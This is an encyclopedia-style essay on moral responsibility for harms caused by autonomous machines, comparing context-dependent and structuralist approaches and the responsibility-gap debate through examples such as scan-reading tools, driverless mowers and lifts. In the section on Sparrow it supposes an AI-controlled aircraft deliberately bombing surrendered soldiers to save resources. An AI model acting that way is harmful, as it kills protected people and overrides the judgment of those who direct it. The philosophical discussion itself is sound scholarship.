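# Context-dependent and structuralist approaches to moral responsibility for autonomous machines

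## What it means to be responsible for what a machine does

Moral responsibility for autonomous machines, a topic in ethics and the philosophy of technology, concerns who should answer when someone is harmed by a machine that works without step-by-step human instruction, such as a self-driving car, a program that reads medical scans or trading software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), traditional accounts of responsibility mostly describe people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences. These accounts fit learning machines badly, because dozens of people may design, sell, buy and supervise one, possibly without any of them being able to predict what it will do with the next case.

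Context-dependent views focus on who put the machine to work in a particular case, for what purpose, and what those people could know and control. Structuralist views focus on the arrangement of people, organisations, rules and machines that made the harm likely. People who argue about a machine accident often mean different things by "responsible", so we need to distinguish these meanings before we can assess either approach fairly.

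### Four senses of the word

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

To be causally responsible for an outcome is to be one of its causes. Suppose the software of a crewless ship misclassifies a fishing boat as rough water and the ship rams it. The software and the decision to sail in fog are both causes of the collision. Porter and colleagues deliberately set a low bar, counting something as a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. This avoids arguments over which cause was most important. Being a cause doesn't imply being to blame, but many people hear blame in the word "cause", so an NHS England document on patient-safety investigations advises investigators to avoid it altogether.

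Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. For example, the person in the driver's seat of a partly automated car must take over when the car can no longer handle the driving. Porter and colleagues propose four tests for whether it is fair to assign such a task. The task should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Requiring the driver to take over instantly fails the achievability test because people cannot switch their attention that fast.

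Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. If a household robot sets fire to a kitchen, its maker may have to pay under strict product liability, even if no one at the company was careless. A negligence claim requires more, namely that the maker owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. How well these rules suit AI is unsettled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main difficulty is that victims struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users all play a part in it.

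Most of the philosophical dispute is about responsibility in the moral sense. A depot manager who knows that a delivery robot's brakes slip on wet ground, and sends it out in a storm, is morally responsible for the pedestrian it knocks down. Porter and colleagues divide this sense in two. An act is attributable to the manager if it was hers, so that others can reasonably ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it if she also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others, and so deserves blame. If she had sent the robot out to bring insulin to a stranded patient, the decision would still have been attributable to her, but she might not have deserved blame.

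A person can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, a laboratory scientist drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She is only causally responsible if she stumbled because of a fly in her eye, but she is also morally responsible if she belongs to a terrorist group and dropped the tube deliberately. The chapter also ties role responsibility closely to moral responsibility, so anyone who neglects the duties of their role may be to blame. Porter and colleagues more cautiously hold that a duty is necessary for legal liability, and usually for blame, but never sufficient for either. Their view suits machines better, because an organisation can easily give someone the duty of watching a machine without the means to do it.

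Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for, or taking the blame for, something that has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having the task of bringing something about or preventing it. Liability is backward-looking because there must be a harm before anyone can be liable for it, and moral blame is usually backward-looking too. Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking. For example, someone has to check the ship's software before it sails, whether or not an accident ever happens.

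Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots: Ethical by Design* (2012), would give most weight to forward-looking responsibility. Their model is the "high reliability organisations" of aviation, health care and nuclear power, where investigators ask what failed before asking who failed, and treat an error chiefly as something to learn from unless the conduct was egregious.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility set conditions that a person must meet before others can fairly blame her. The control condition requires that she had enough control over what happened. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that she could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome, for instance because she was not under duress. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy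 entry lists freedom to choose as a separate third condition, but Porter and colleagues include it in control, which makes little difference in cases involving machines.

Automation often moves control from one person to another. In several countries, computers now largely decide on student loans, social benefits, tax returns and speeding tickets. The official at the counter once had some discretion in applying the rules and now has little. That discretion has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn the policy into code. It would be odd to blame the official for a decision she cannot alter, or to conclude that nobody had any power over it.

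The knowledge condition shifts as well, because what people should have known depends on how much experience their profession has had. The encyclopedia's example is a programmer who, in the early days of the Internet, released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself. It spread much faster than he had expected. In 1990 the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience anyone had with such programs. Today hardly anyone would accept inexperience as an excuse. Buyers of learning machines are in a similar position, since the first hospital to install one could plead inexperience more fairly than the thousandth.

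Some philosophers think that a learning machine can cause harm without any human meeting both conditions. This would create a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

### Autonomous, opaque, unpredictable

Three words do a lot of work in these arguments, and each invites confusion.

Philosophers and engineers use "autonomous" differently. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own, and can govern her behaviour by them. In engineering, an autonomous machine carries out complex tasks for long stretches, in surroundings no one can fully predict, without a human directing each step. The European Union's AI Act uses the engineering sense in its definition of AI systems, which includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic,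 Basti and Holstein, 2024) starts from this definition. A robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of autonomy in the engineering sense but none in the philosophical sense. An argument that confuses the two can make it seem that a machine has relieved its owners of a moral burden merely by working unattended.

A machine is opaque when no one, including its makers, can tell why it produced a given output. It is unpredictable when no one can foresee its individual outputs, even if people know its error rate. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems so that people can answer for them, also lists the underlying properties separately, as the ability to learn and the "black-box" character.

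A fair die is unpredictable but not opaque. We understand how it works and know that sixes come up about one time in six, but no one can predict the next roll. A fixed scoring program may be predictable and still opaque to its user, who gets the same score for the same file every time without knowing how the program calculates it. Some American judges have sentenced people with the help of risk scores they did not fully understand, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. Disclosing the algorithm would remove that obstacle, but it would not make a large neural network transparent, because even its engineers do not fully understand how it works.

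Unpredictability and opacity excuse different people. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for the deployer, the person or organisation that decides to put a machine to use. A deployer who knows that a tool misses four tumours in every hundred knows that some patients will suffer, even without knowing which ones. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson (2008), in *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots*, apply similar reasoning to producers. Because no one can test a system in every situation it will meet, they hold the producer responsible for making sure it works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, and they want further safeguards for the accidents that still happen. Opacity affects the operator more, the person who runs or watches the machine while it works. She cannot inspect its reasoning, so she can check its answers only by doing the job again herself, which takes time.

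### The two approaches

On the context-dependent approach, who is responsible for a machine's behaviour depends on the facts of each use. The inquiry starts with the people closest to that use, usually the deployer and the operator, and their responsibility depends on what each could know and control. Different people can therefore be responsible when the same machine makes the same mistake in different settings.

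On the structuralist approach, responsibility belongs to the socio-technical system that produced the behaviour, meaning the people, organisations, rules and machines that work together and shape one another. People share in this responsibility according to their position in the system. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues hold such a view, describing responsibility as a role within the system instead of a trait of an individual.

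"Context-dependent" and "structuralist" each label a group of views, and most writers in each group call their position something else. Several have drawn roughly the same distinction. At the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2024), one speaker contrasted an "interactionist" approach, which assigns moral and legal responsibility for particular AI harms, with a "structuralist" one, on which people bear political responsibility because they take part in the structures that produce injustice. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, proposed a "structural ethics" of whole social and material arrangements. Arzroomchilar (2022), in *"Structural Ethics" as a Framework to Study the Moral Role of Non-Humans*, contrasts it with the "individualistic" ethics that looks at a person's action apart from its surroundings, and agrees with Brey that structural ethics should supplement individualistic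 ethics rather than replace it.

Other distinctions sound similar but divide the field differently. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's "two main approaches", the classical and the pragmatic, differ on whether a machine can itself bear some degree of responsibility. Both a structuralist and someone who judges case by case can deny that it can. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), "structural" and "contextual" refer to what the developer and the deployer each answer for within a single supply chain.

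### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how the approaches work. Two hospitals buy the same tool for reading chest scans. The tool is opaque, and it is autonomous in the engineers' sense. Its maker disclosed that it missed four in every hundred tumours in testing. A radiologist must sign off each result. In one hospital she has as long as she needs to look at the scan herself. In the other she must sign off 240 scans in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. In each hospital, the tool marks a scan as clear, the radiologist signs, and the patient turns out to have a tumour.

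Under the context-dependent approach, the radiologist in the hospital with time is answerable for the missed diagnosis if she meets two conditions: control, meaning she could have seen the tumour if she had looked, and knowledge, meaning she knew that the tool sometimes misses one. Whether she deserves blame depends on how carefully she looked. The verdict changes if several competent colleagues also find nothing when they read the scan without the tool, because then she could not reasonably have known about the tumour. If the hospital kept the error rate from her, much of the responsibility passes to the hospital.

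Trust is harder to weigh. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they supposed that its automated Aegis defence system gave it information they lacked. A radiologist with plenty of time may defer to a tool in the same way, and someone taking a context-dependent approach would want to know whether her training had warned her against it.

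In the quota hospital the same questions get different answers. Two minutes may be enough to glance at a scan and sign, but hardly enough to read it independently. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for reforming the law of civil wrongs, would have courts compare the parties' fault in such cases by asking whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment. By that standard most of the responsibility goes to the managers who set the quota, because they controlled the pace of work and could foresee that such rushed checks would miss tumours. The radiologist's role also fails two of the tests that Porter and colleagues set, since she cannot achieve the task and it conflicts with her duty of care to patients. They warn that in practice she may still take the blame because she signed last, becoming a "liability sink" in law and a "moral crumple zone" in public opinion. She would bear much more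 responsibility, though, if the quota was loosely enforced and she could have set doubtful scans aside without penalty, or if the tool had marked this scan as uncertain.

A structuralist first examines the arrangements around the radiologist, even when the radiologist had enough time. They ask why only one person was in a position to catch the tool's mistake before it affected the patient, whether anyone collects the missed tumours and reports them to the maker, and whether the hospital tested the tool on its own patients before relying on it. If these arrangements were sound, the missed tumour is part of the risk that remains despite them, and a structuralist has little to add to how we would ordinarily judge the radiologist. But if the misses cluster in images from one ageing scanner, and the hospital and the maker both knew, they bear a large share of the responsibility, even if a more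 careful radiologist would have caught this tumour.

Arzroomchilar offers a useful thought experiment for the quota hospital, which is to remove one element of the arrangement and see how much the outcome changes. If another competent radiologist took over, tumours would still be missed, but fewer would be missed without the quota. The quota therefore matters more than the person, which turns attention to everyone who keeps it in place, from the managers to whoever funds the hospital by the number of scans. The law may already give them duties. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and a radiologist with two minutes per scan has trouble exercising either. Her own responsibility is mostly forward-looking, and consists of reporting the effects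 of the pace and pressing for a change.

Here too, the facts can change who is most responsible. Software that detects lung cancer is especially useful in poorer regions with too few radiologists. If the quota hospital has the only radiologist for miles, and a slower pace would leave many patients' scans unread, the managers bear less of the responsibility and the health ministry bears more. If one manager invented the quota to earn a bonus, against the hospital's own rules, a structuralist would still ask why nobody stopped him, but under both approaches he would be the most responsible.

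## The argument that no one is responsible for a learning machine

In both hospitals the maker had disclosed how often the tool missed a tumour, so it was possible to plan for its mistakes. Planning is harder when a machine goes on learning after the sale, because it may do things that nobody has seen it do before. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one is responsible for some of the harm such machines cause. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

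1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, so they lack that control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore no one is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

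Matthias counts knowledge as part of control, and he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He argues at length that makers and operators lack control, but largely assumes that the machine is not responsible. The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody else, such as a regulator who approved the machine, could be responsible.

### Why learning differs from a defect

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. By specifying what the machine will do, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns her house down with a candle that burned normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. A few accidents are no one's fault. When a technician on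 Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, we don't blame her, and society bears the loss.

Suppose the rover steers itself and learns. It photographs each stretch of ground, records an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to judge similar ground later. If it then falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can argue that the learning method was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars.

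A manufacturer can in principle find and remove a defect, but removing all the errors from a learning machine would mean removing the learning. This is true at least of reinforcement learning, where a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Matthias gives the example of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and they should adjust again when it ends. They can only do so by trial and error. If one of these lifts strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may have had no way to predict or prevent the delay, even if it can prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible.

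This reasoning works best for machines that learn while in use. If a tool stops learning before delivery, its maker can test exactly what the customer will get, so Matthias's case has to rest on opacity. A neural network is stored as a large table of numerical weights. Its makers can try it on test cases, but they cannot read off from the weights what it has learned or, more importantly, what it hasn't. That is a weaker reason to say they lack control. As Matthias points out, we cannot look inside other people's heads either, and we use examinations to find out what they know.

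He doesn't want society to give up these machines. He thinks we cannot do without them in medical diagnosis or traffic control, so law and morality must find some way to deal with the gap.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we could charge when a machine does it.

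If the programmers warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it out anyway takes on the responsibility. Besides, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, but Sparrow argues that it becomes unfair to hold her responsible as weapons choose more for themselves. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that officers are responsible for existing autonomous weapons in the same way. But shells don't choose their targets, and he argues that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less the officer's orders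 determine whom it kills.

As for the machine, Sparrow thinks that only something we could punish can be morally responsible, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that called for our sympathy, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die in place of a human soldier.

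Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He expects robots to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. He also believes a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe our enemies and their families that much respect. So he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

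The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges his claim about punishment, but the conclusion that the machine isn't responsible doesn't depend on that claim. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use a simpler test, on which a moral agent must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most philosophers think autonomous machines fail this test, even if they have goals and pursue them. If a robot did pass, the people who built and deployed it could also be responsible. The harder question is whether those people really lack control.

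### What an error rate lets people foresee

A known error rate makes unpredictability a weaker excuse. Matthias considers this objection in a footnote, where he imagines that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He answers that such a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

This conclusion is premature. The artillery officer has no guarantee either, and hardly anyone would excuse her on that ground. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that, on his view, a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it. If so, she can be responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Matthias comes close to conceding this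 when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, though he calls that "a different point".

Someone who believes in the gap can accept that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but deny that she is responsible for the deaths. If the risk was reasonable, she did nothing wrong, and the families have nobody to blame. This is a good reply about blame, but it is less convincing as a reason why she owes the families no explanation, since she knew she was risking deaths like these.

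An error rate is also useful only if it describes the machine as it is now. A figure from before delivery may mean little for a lift that has spent two years adapting to its building. The rate must cover the right kind of error too. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and injures a small child while running around the flat. Its maker might know exactly how often the dog bumps into furniture at walking pace but have no figure for galloping. The maker could still have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might find a dangerous one. Whether such a vague expectation is enough for blame depends partly on how hard it would have been to act on it, and a speed limit would have been easy to add.

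### Whom lack of control excuses

A person may lack control at the moment of an accident because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver can barely control his car, but he could have decided not to get into it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the blame in such cases indirect, and point out that it can fall on someone other than the person who lost control. If you sabotage someone's car, you may be indirectly to blame for the crash.

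They apply this to machines by distinguishing operators from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Suppose the safety officers at an industrial plant fail to put crucial safeguards in place, and a machine injures a worker. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, but the safety officers don't. Likewise, if a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are responsible even though nobody was driving. Schulzke makes a related reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looking for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions.

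If lack of control were always an excuse, it would excuse far too much. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a paradox in which technology gives us more control over our surroundings but also creates risks that we can hardly control. People who create such risks shouldn't escape responsibility just because those risks are hard to control.

However, indirect blame requires that someone was at fault earlier, and sometimes no one was. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, because a false alarm is less dangerous. A healthy patient then receives a cancer diagnosis, with the distress and expense that follow. The designers made the right choice, and the clinic had no expert who could check the result.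 If anyone is responsible, that person has done nothing wrong.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible without fault, and that AI therefore leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is owing an account of one's conduct to those it harmed. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

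His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can clear himself by showing that he took care.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to guard against hitting people leaves him with a duty to answer for having hit someone. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the case, but admits that the argument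 is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement.

Suppose Carol designed the software for a self-driving car, which speeds up on clear roads but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, though whoever contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. So are testers, regulators and anyone else who contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes. Someone whose faulty backup system would have crashed the car if something else hadn't crashed it first is not answerable, because she didn't cause anything.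 Still, so many people are answerable that holding them all to account is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

People who believe in the responsibility gap will object that nobody on the list is to blame. Kiener replies that a lack of responsibility is a problem only where we need someone to be responsible. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and this doesn't trouble us. He doubts that we would also need blame once everyone involved answers to the victims, unless their answers revealed a fault.

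The objection is more serious if it concerns what the answers contain. Sparrow says that a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The lorry driver can tell the parents everything he did and why. Carol and Dan can explain their own choices, but if the software is opaque, neither can explain why the car classified the fog as clear road. A family could hear many honest accounts of careful work and still not know why their daughter died. Kiener says that being answerable doesn't require a sophisticated explanation, so his view can withstand the objection. But it promises victims the least when the software is opaque, and those are the cases where they most need an explanation.

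### A lack of control rather than of blame

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because the harms machines cause are either blameless or indirectly someone's fault. In their later paper, they claim that the idea of a gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine does, but we cannot blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, we have a reason to blame someone, and that we can only have a reason to do what we can do. So if blame is fitting, we can blame someone, and there is no gap.

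They suspect that responsibility gaps seem real because people compare machines with human adults. A human pilot would be guilty of what Sparrow's bomber does, so the bomber's act looks like a crime with no one to blame. Young children would be a better comparison, and we don't think there is a responsibility gap when a young child does some damage.

The real problem, in their view, is a "control gap", in which a machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. The test is whether the machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable for that kind of machine. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, while a sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes doesn't. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, for instance by letting operators intervene effectively, adding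 safety barriers or keeping drones away from built-up areas. If they neglect this duty and someone gets hurt, they are indirectly to blame. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human may still be unacceptable, because we may forgive weaknesses in humans that we wouldn't accept in a machine.

One advantage of this account is that people can use it to decide what to do before anyone gets hurt. The charge of incoherence is less convincing, because it depends on a definition that Sparrow could reject. He can coherently say that nobody should use a weapon unless someone will be responsible for the deaths it causes, and that an autonomous weapon doesn't meet this condition, without claiming that blame is fitting after the bombing.

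Even if every control gap were closed, some harm would remain that nobody could be blamed for. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks regard such harm as accidental, much as Matthias does the loss of the remotely steered rover. But Matthias worries about a growing number of such cases. A company that sells a million learning machines can expect blameless accidents every year and still make a profit, which makes it harder to accept that the victims were simply unlucky than it would be after a single accident.

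### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the dispute has made little progress because it repeats an older one. Philosophers used to assume that people are responsible because they have capacities such as control, and that we should hold them responsible only if they are. Many read P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" as arguing instead that our practice of responding to one another with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes determines who is responsible.

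Sparrow starts from the capacities that responsibility requires, finds no one who has them, and concludes that there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich also starts from capacities, but thinks that control over risk is enough. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our responsibility practices, which they think can adapt to new machines, and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes there is a gap.

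Those who start from practices need to explain why small children wouldn't become responsible for everything they did if people began to blame them for it. The usual answer is that our reactions must also be fitting. The same problem arises with robots, because psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame them, and this has to be reconciled with the view that robots aren't responsible. If we start from capacities instead, we need to explain why so many people's reactions are mistaken.

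The diagnosis helps to explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other, but not why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree, since both start from capacities. Agreeing to start from practices wouldn't remove Sparrow's worry either, because he could still say that it isn't fitting to resent an officer for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" covers several things, which is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four.

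### Unforeseen and unexplained

Matthias treats unpredictability and opacity as parts of a single problem, but behaviour that nobody predicted can sometimes be explained afterwards. After the robot dog hurts the child, its maker may be able to work out that it was galloping to save its battery, even though nobody expected it to gallop. The hospitals' scan-reading tool is opaque, so it may be impossible to discover whether a particular miss came from the maker's training images, the hospital's ageing scanner or neither.

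In the hospital case, someone may be responsible even though we cannot tell who. Oimann and Tollon insist that this is not a responsibility gap, because in a true gap no one is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) likewise proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Any account of responsibility for learning machines therefore has to explain who is responsible when nobody could have foreseen what the machine did, and who is responsible when nobody can find out why it did it.

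## Responsibility settled by the situation of use

People who take the context-dependent approach ask much the same question about unforeseen and unexplained behaviour, namely what someone knew about the machine and could do about it when they chose to use it. Two accidents in 2016 show why they expect the answer to vary. In February, a self-driving car Google was testing in California hit a bus, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a truck and crashed into it, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

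Both companies could have been right, although Tesla had an obvious interest in its answer. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) bases an example on each accident. He thinks the person in the car is responsible for how it drives if she supervises it and would take over when necessary. He thinks the makers are mainly responsible if they monitor the car and keep adjusting it until it drives as they think it should.

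On this view, whether someone meets the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility depends on facts about her at a particular time, such as what she had read about the machine and whether she could reach the brake. These facts change from one use to the next, even if the machine stays the same. So we cannot use a general rule to assign responsibility to the owner or the manufacturer before we know what happened.

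This conclusion still allows for general principles, such as that people who knowingly put others in serious danger should answer for it. It also allows a legislature to make manufacturers pay for every accident, since liability can follow a fixed rule even if blame can't. And if nearly all the owners of a product have the same instructions and the same off switch, we can often guess the verdict in advance, though an owner must still be able to show that her case was different.

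### Facts that change the verdict

Suppose a town council's driverless mower, which plans its own route, injures a man asleep in the grass. If this happened on a fenced football pitch at five in the morning, the parks manager who sent the mower out had little reason to expect anyone there. If it happened in a public park on a Sunday afternoon, she should have expected people to be lying on the grass. The mower failed in the same way in both places, but she is much more to blame in the park.

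The maker's responsibility also depends on the task. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that people may develop software for one purpose and later use it for another, as when police use medical face recognition for surveillance. If the maker sold the mower only for fenced pitches, the manager created a new risk by moving it to the park. But if the maker advertised it for parks, it should have made sure that the mower could detect someone lying down. Martin similarly argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a company selling a system into a particular setting is responsible for the ethical implications of using it there.

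The manager's responsibility also depends on her choice of machine. She has more to answer for if, to save a little money, she rejected a model that stops its blades near a warm body. If every driverless mower on the market has the same weakness, she has to explain why she didn't send a person with an ordinary mower, and being unable to find anyone to do the job may be a good reason.

Supervising a machine makes someone responsible for the harm it does only if they could have intervened. A groundsman walking beside the mower with a stop button could have prevented the injury. If he was watching six mowers on a screen, he may have had no chance to prevent it. Some military defence systems react to incoming missiles faster than any human could, so it would be pointless to blame the officer on duty for failing to intervene. We should instead consider the responsibility of whoever decided to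 let the system fire by itself.

Warnings shift responsibility to the people who receive them only if they help those people understand the danger. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. The manufacturer had in a sense warned her, but the warnings were so frequent and obscure that they made her less alert.

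Finally, Nyholm notes that many responsibilities depend on someone's role or on rights such as ownership, not on direct control. If the groundsman's job includes checking the grass before the mower starts, and he skips the check, he is partly to blame even if he never touched the mower. A jogger who could have noticed the sleeping man had no such duty.

These facts can't be added up, because some of them matter only in combination. A clear warning about what to watch for and a button to stop the mower each do little to make the groundsman responsible without the other. It is often possible to say that the manager was more responsible than the groundsman, but not by how much.

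### Partner or tool

Nyholm supports his verdicts with an account of what kind of agent a machine is. An automated car pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules, while someone else can stop it or take over. It cannot discuss the reasons for what it did or defend itself against criticism. In these respects it resembles a small child.

Nyholm regards an automated car and the people in charge of it as collaborators, because people choose its destination and the rules it follows. The car is like a girl whose father tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure that she does it properly. Nyholm thinks that father and daughter are gardening together, although she does most of the work. A girl who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting on her own initiative, which an automated car never does. When an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative,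 the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. In the same way, the humans are responsible for what they and the machine do together.

To find out which humans, Nyholm suggests five questions:

- Who supervises and controls the machine while it is running by itself?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences does its behaviour follow?
- Who is in the best position to observe what it does?
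- Who understands, at least roughly, how it works?

He would ask the same questions about a military robot, where the candidates for responsibility include the officers who set its goals and the engineers who adjust it to suit them. He accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if humans completely lost control of a machine, or if a robot appeared from nowhere and joined a battle. But he doesn't think our fears about such cases should determine how we judge machines we can stop and update.

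Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible in these cases but denies that supervision amounts to collaboration. On Michael Bratman's account, two friends taking a walk together differ from strangers who happen to walk side by side because each friend intends that *they* go for a walk, each intends to fit in with the other's plans, and both know this. A car can take its passenger home without intending that they go home together. The passenger is using the car, and Köhler thinks this is enough to explain why humans are responsible.

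We already have norms for using things that act by themselves, because we use animals. Someone who sells police dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure handlers can control them, and warn buyers of the dangers. The handler must keep the dog from hurting bystanders and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler would hold designers and users of AI to stricter norms, because they have much more control over a machine than a trainer has over a dog.

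Köhler's account seems better because it doesn't require us to believe that a car has intentions about what "we" are doing, and because it explains makers' responsibility more easily. A company that sold a badly tested car and then stopped monitoring it no longer supervises or observes the car and can't stop it, so the answers to most of Nyholm's questions count against holding the company responsible. Under Köhler's norms, the company is responsible because it shouldn't have sold the car in that state. Nyholm's questions are still useful for identifying who had control and knowledge at the time of the accident, whether or not anyone was collaborating.

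### Programs that rewrite themselves

A breeder is less responsible for a dog's behaviour once the dog has spent years with a new owner, and a designer might hope to be excused for a program's behaviour in the same way. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They describe the program's behaviour as controlled by a table, and distinguish tables that the program cannot modify from those it can modify partly or completely.

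Grodzinsky and colleagues base their answer on the designer's view of the program. A user who sees only what a program does may find it hard to tell from a being that makes choices, but the designer can see whether the table is fixed. If it is, they hold the designer fully responsible for the program's behaviour. Even if the program can rewrite the whole table and has something like learning and intentions, they think the designer has "strong moral responsibility".

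Designers are plausibly still responsible for what a program does after it learns, because they decided what it could learn and change. The maker of the galloping robot dog, for instance, could have let it learn new gaits while limiting its speed.

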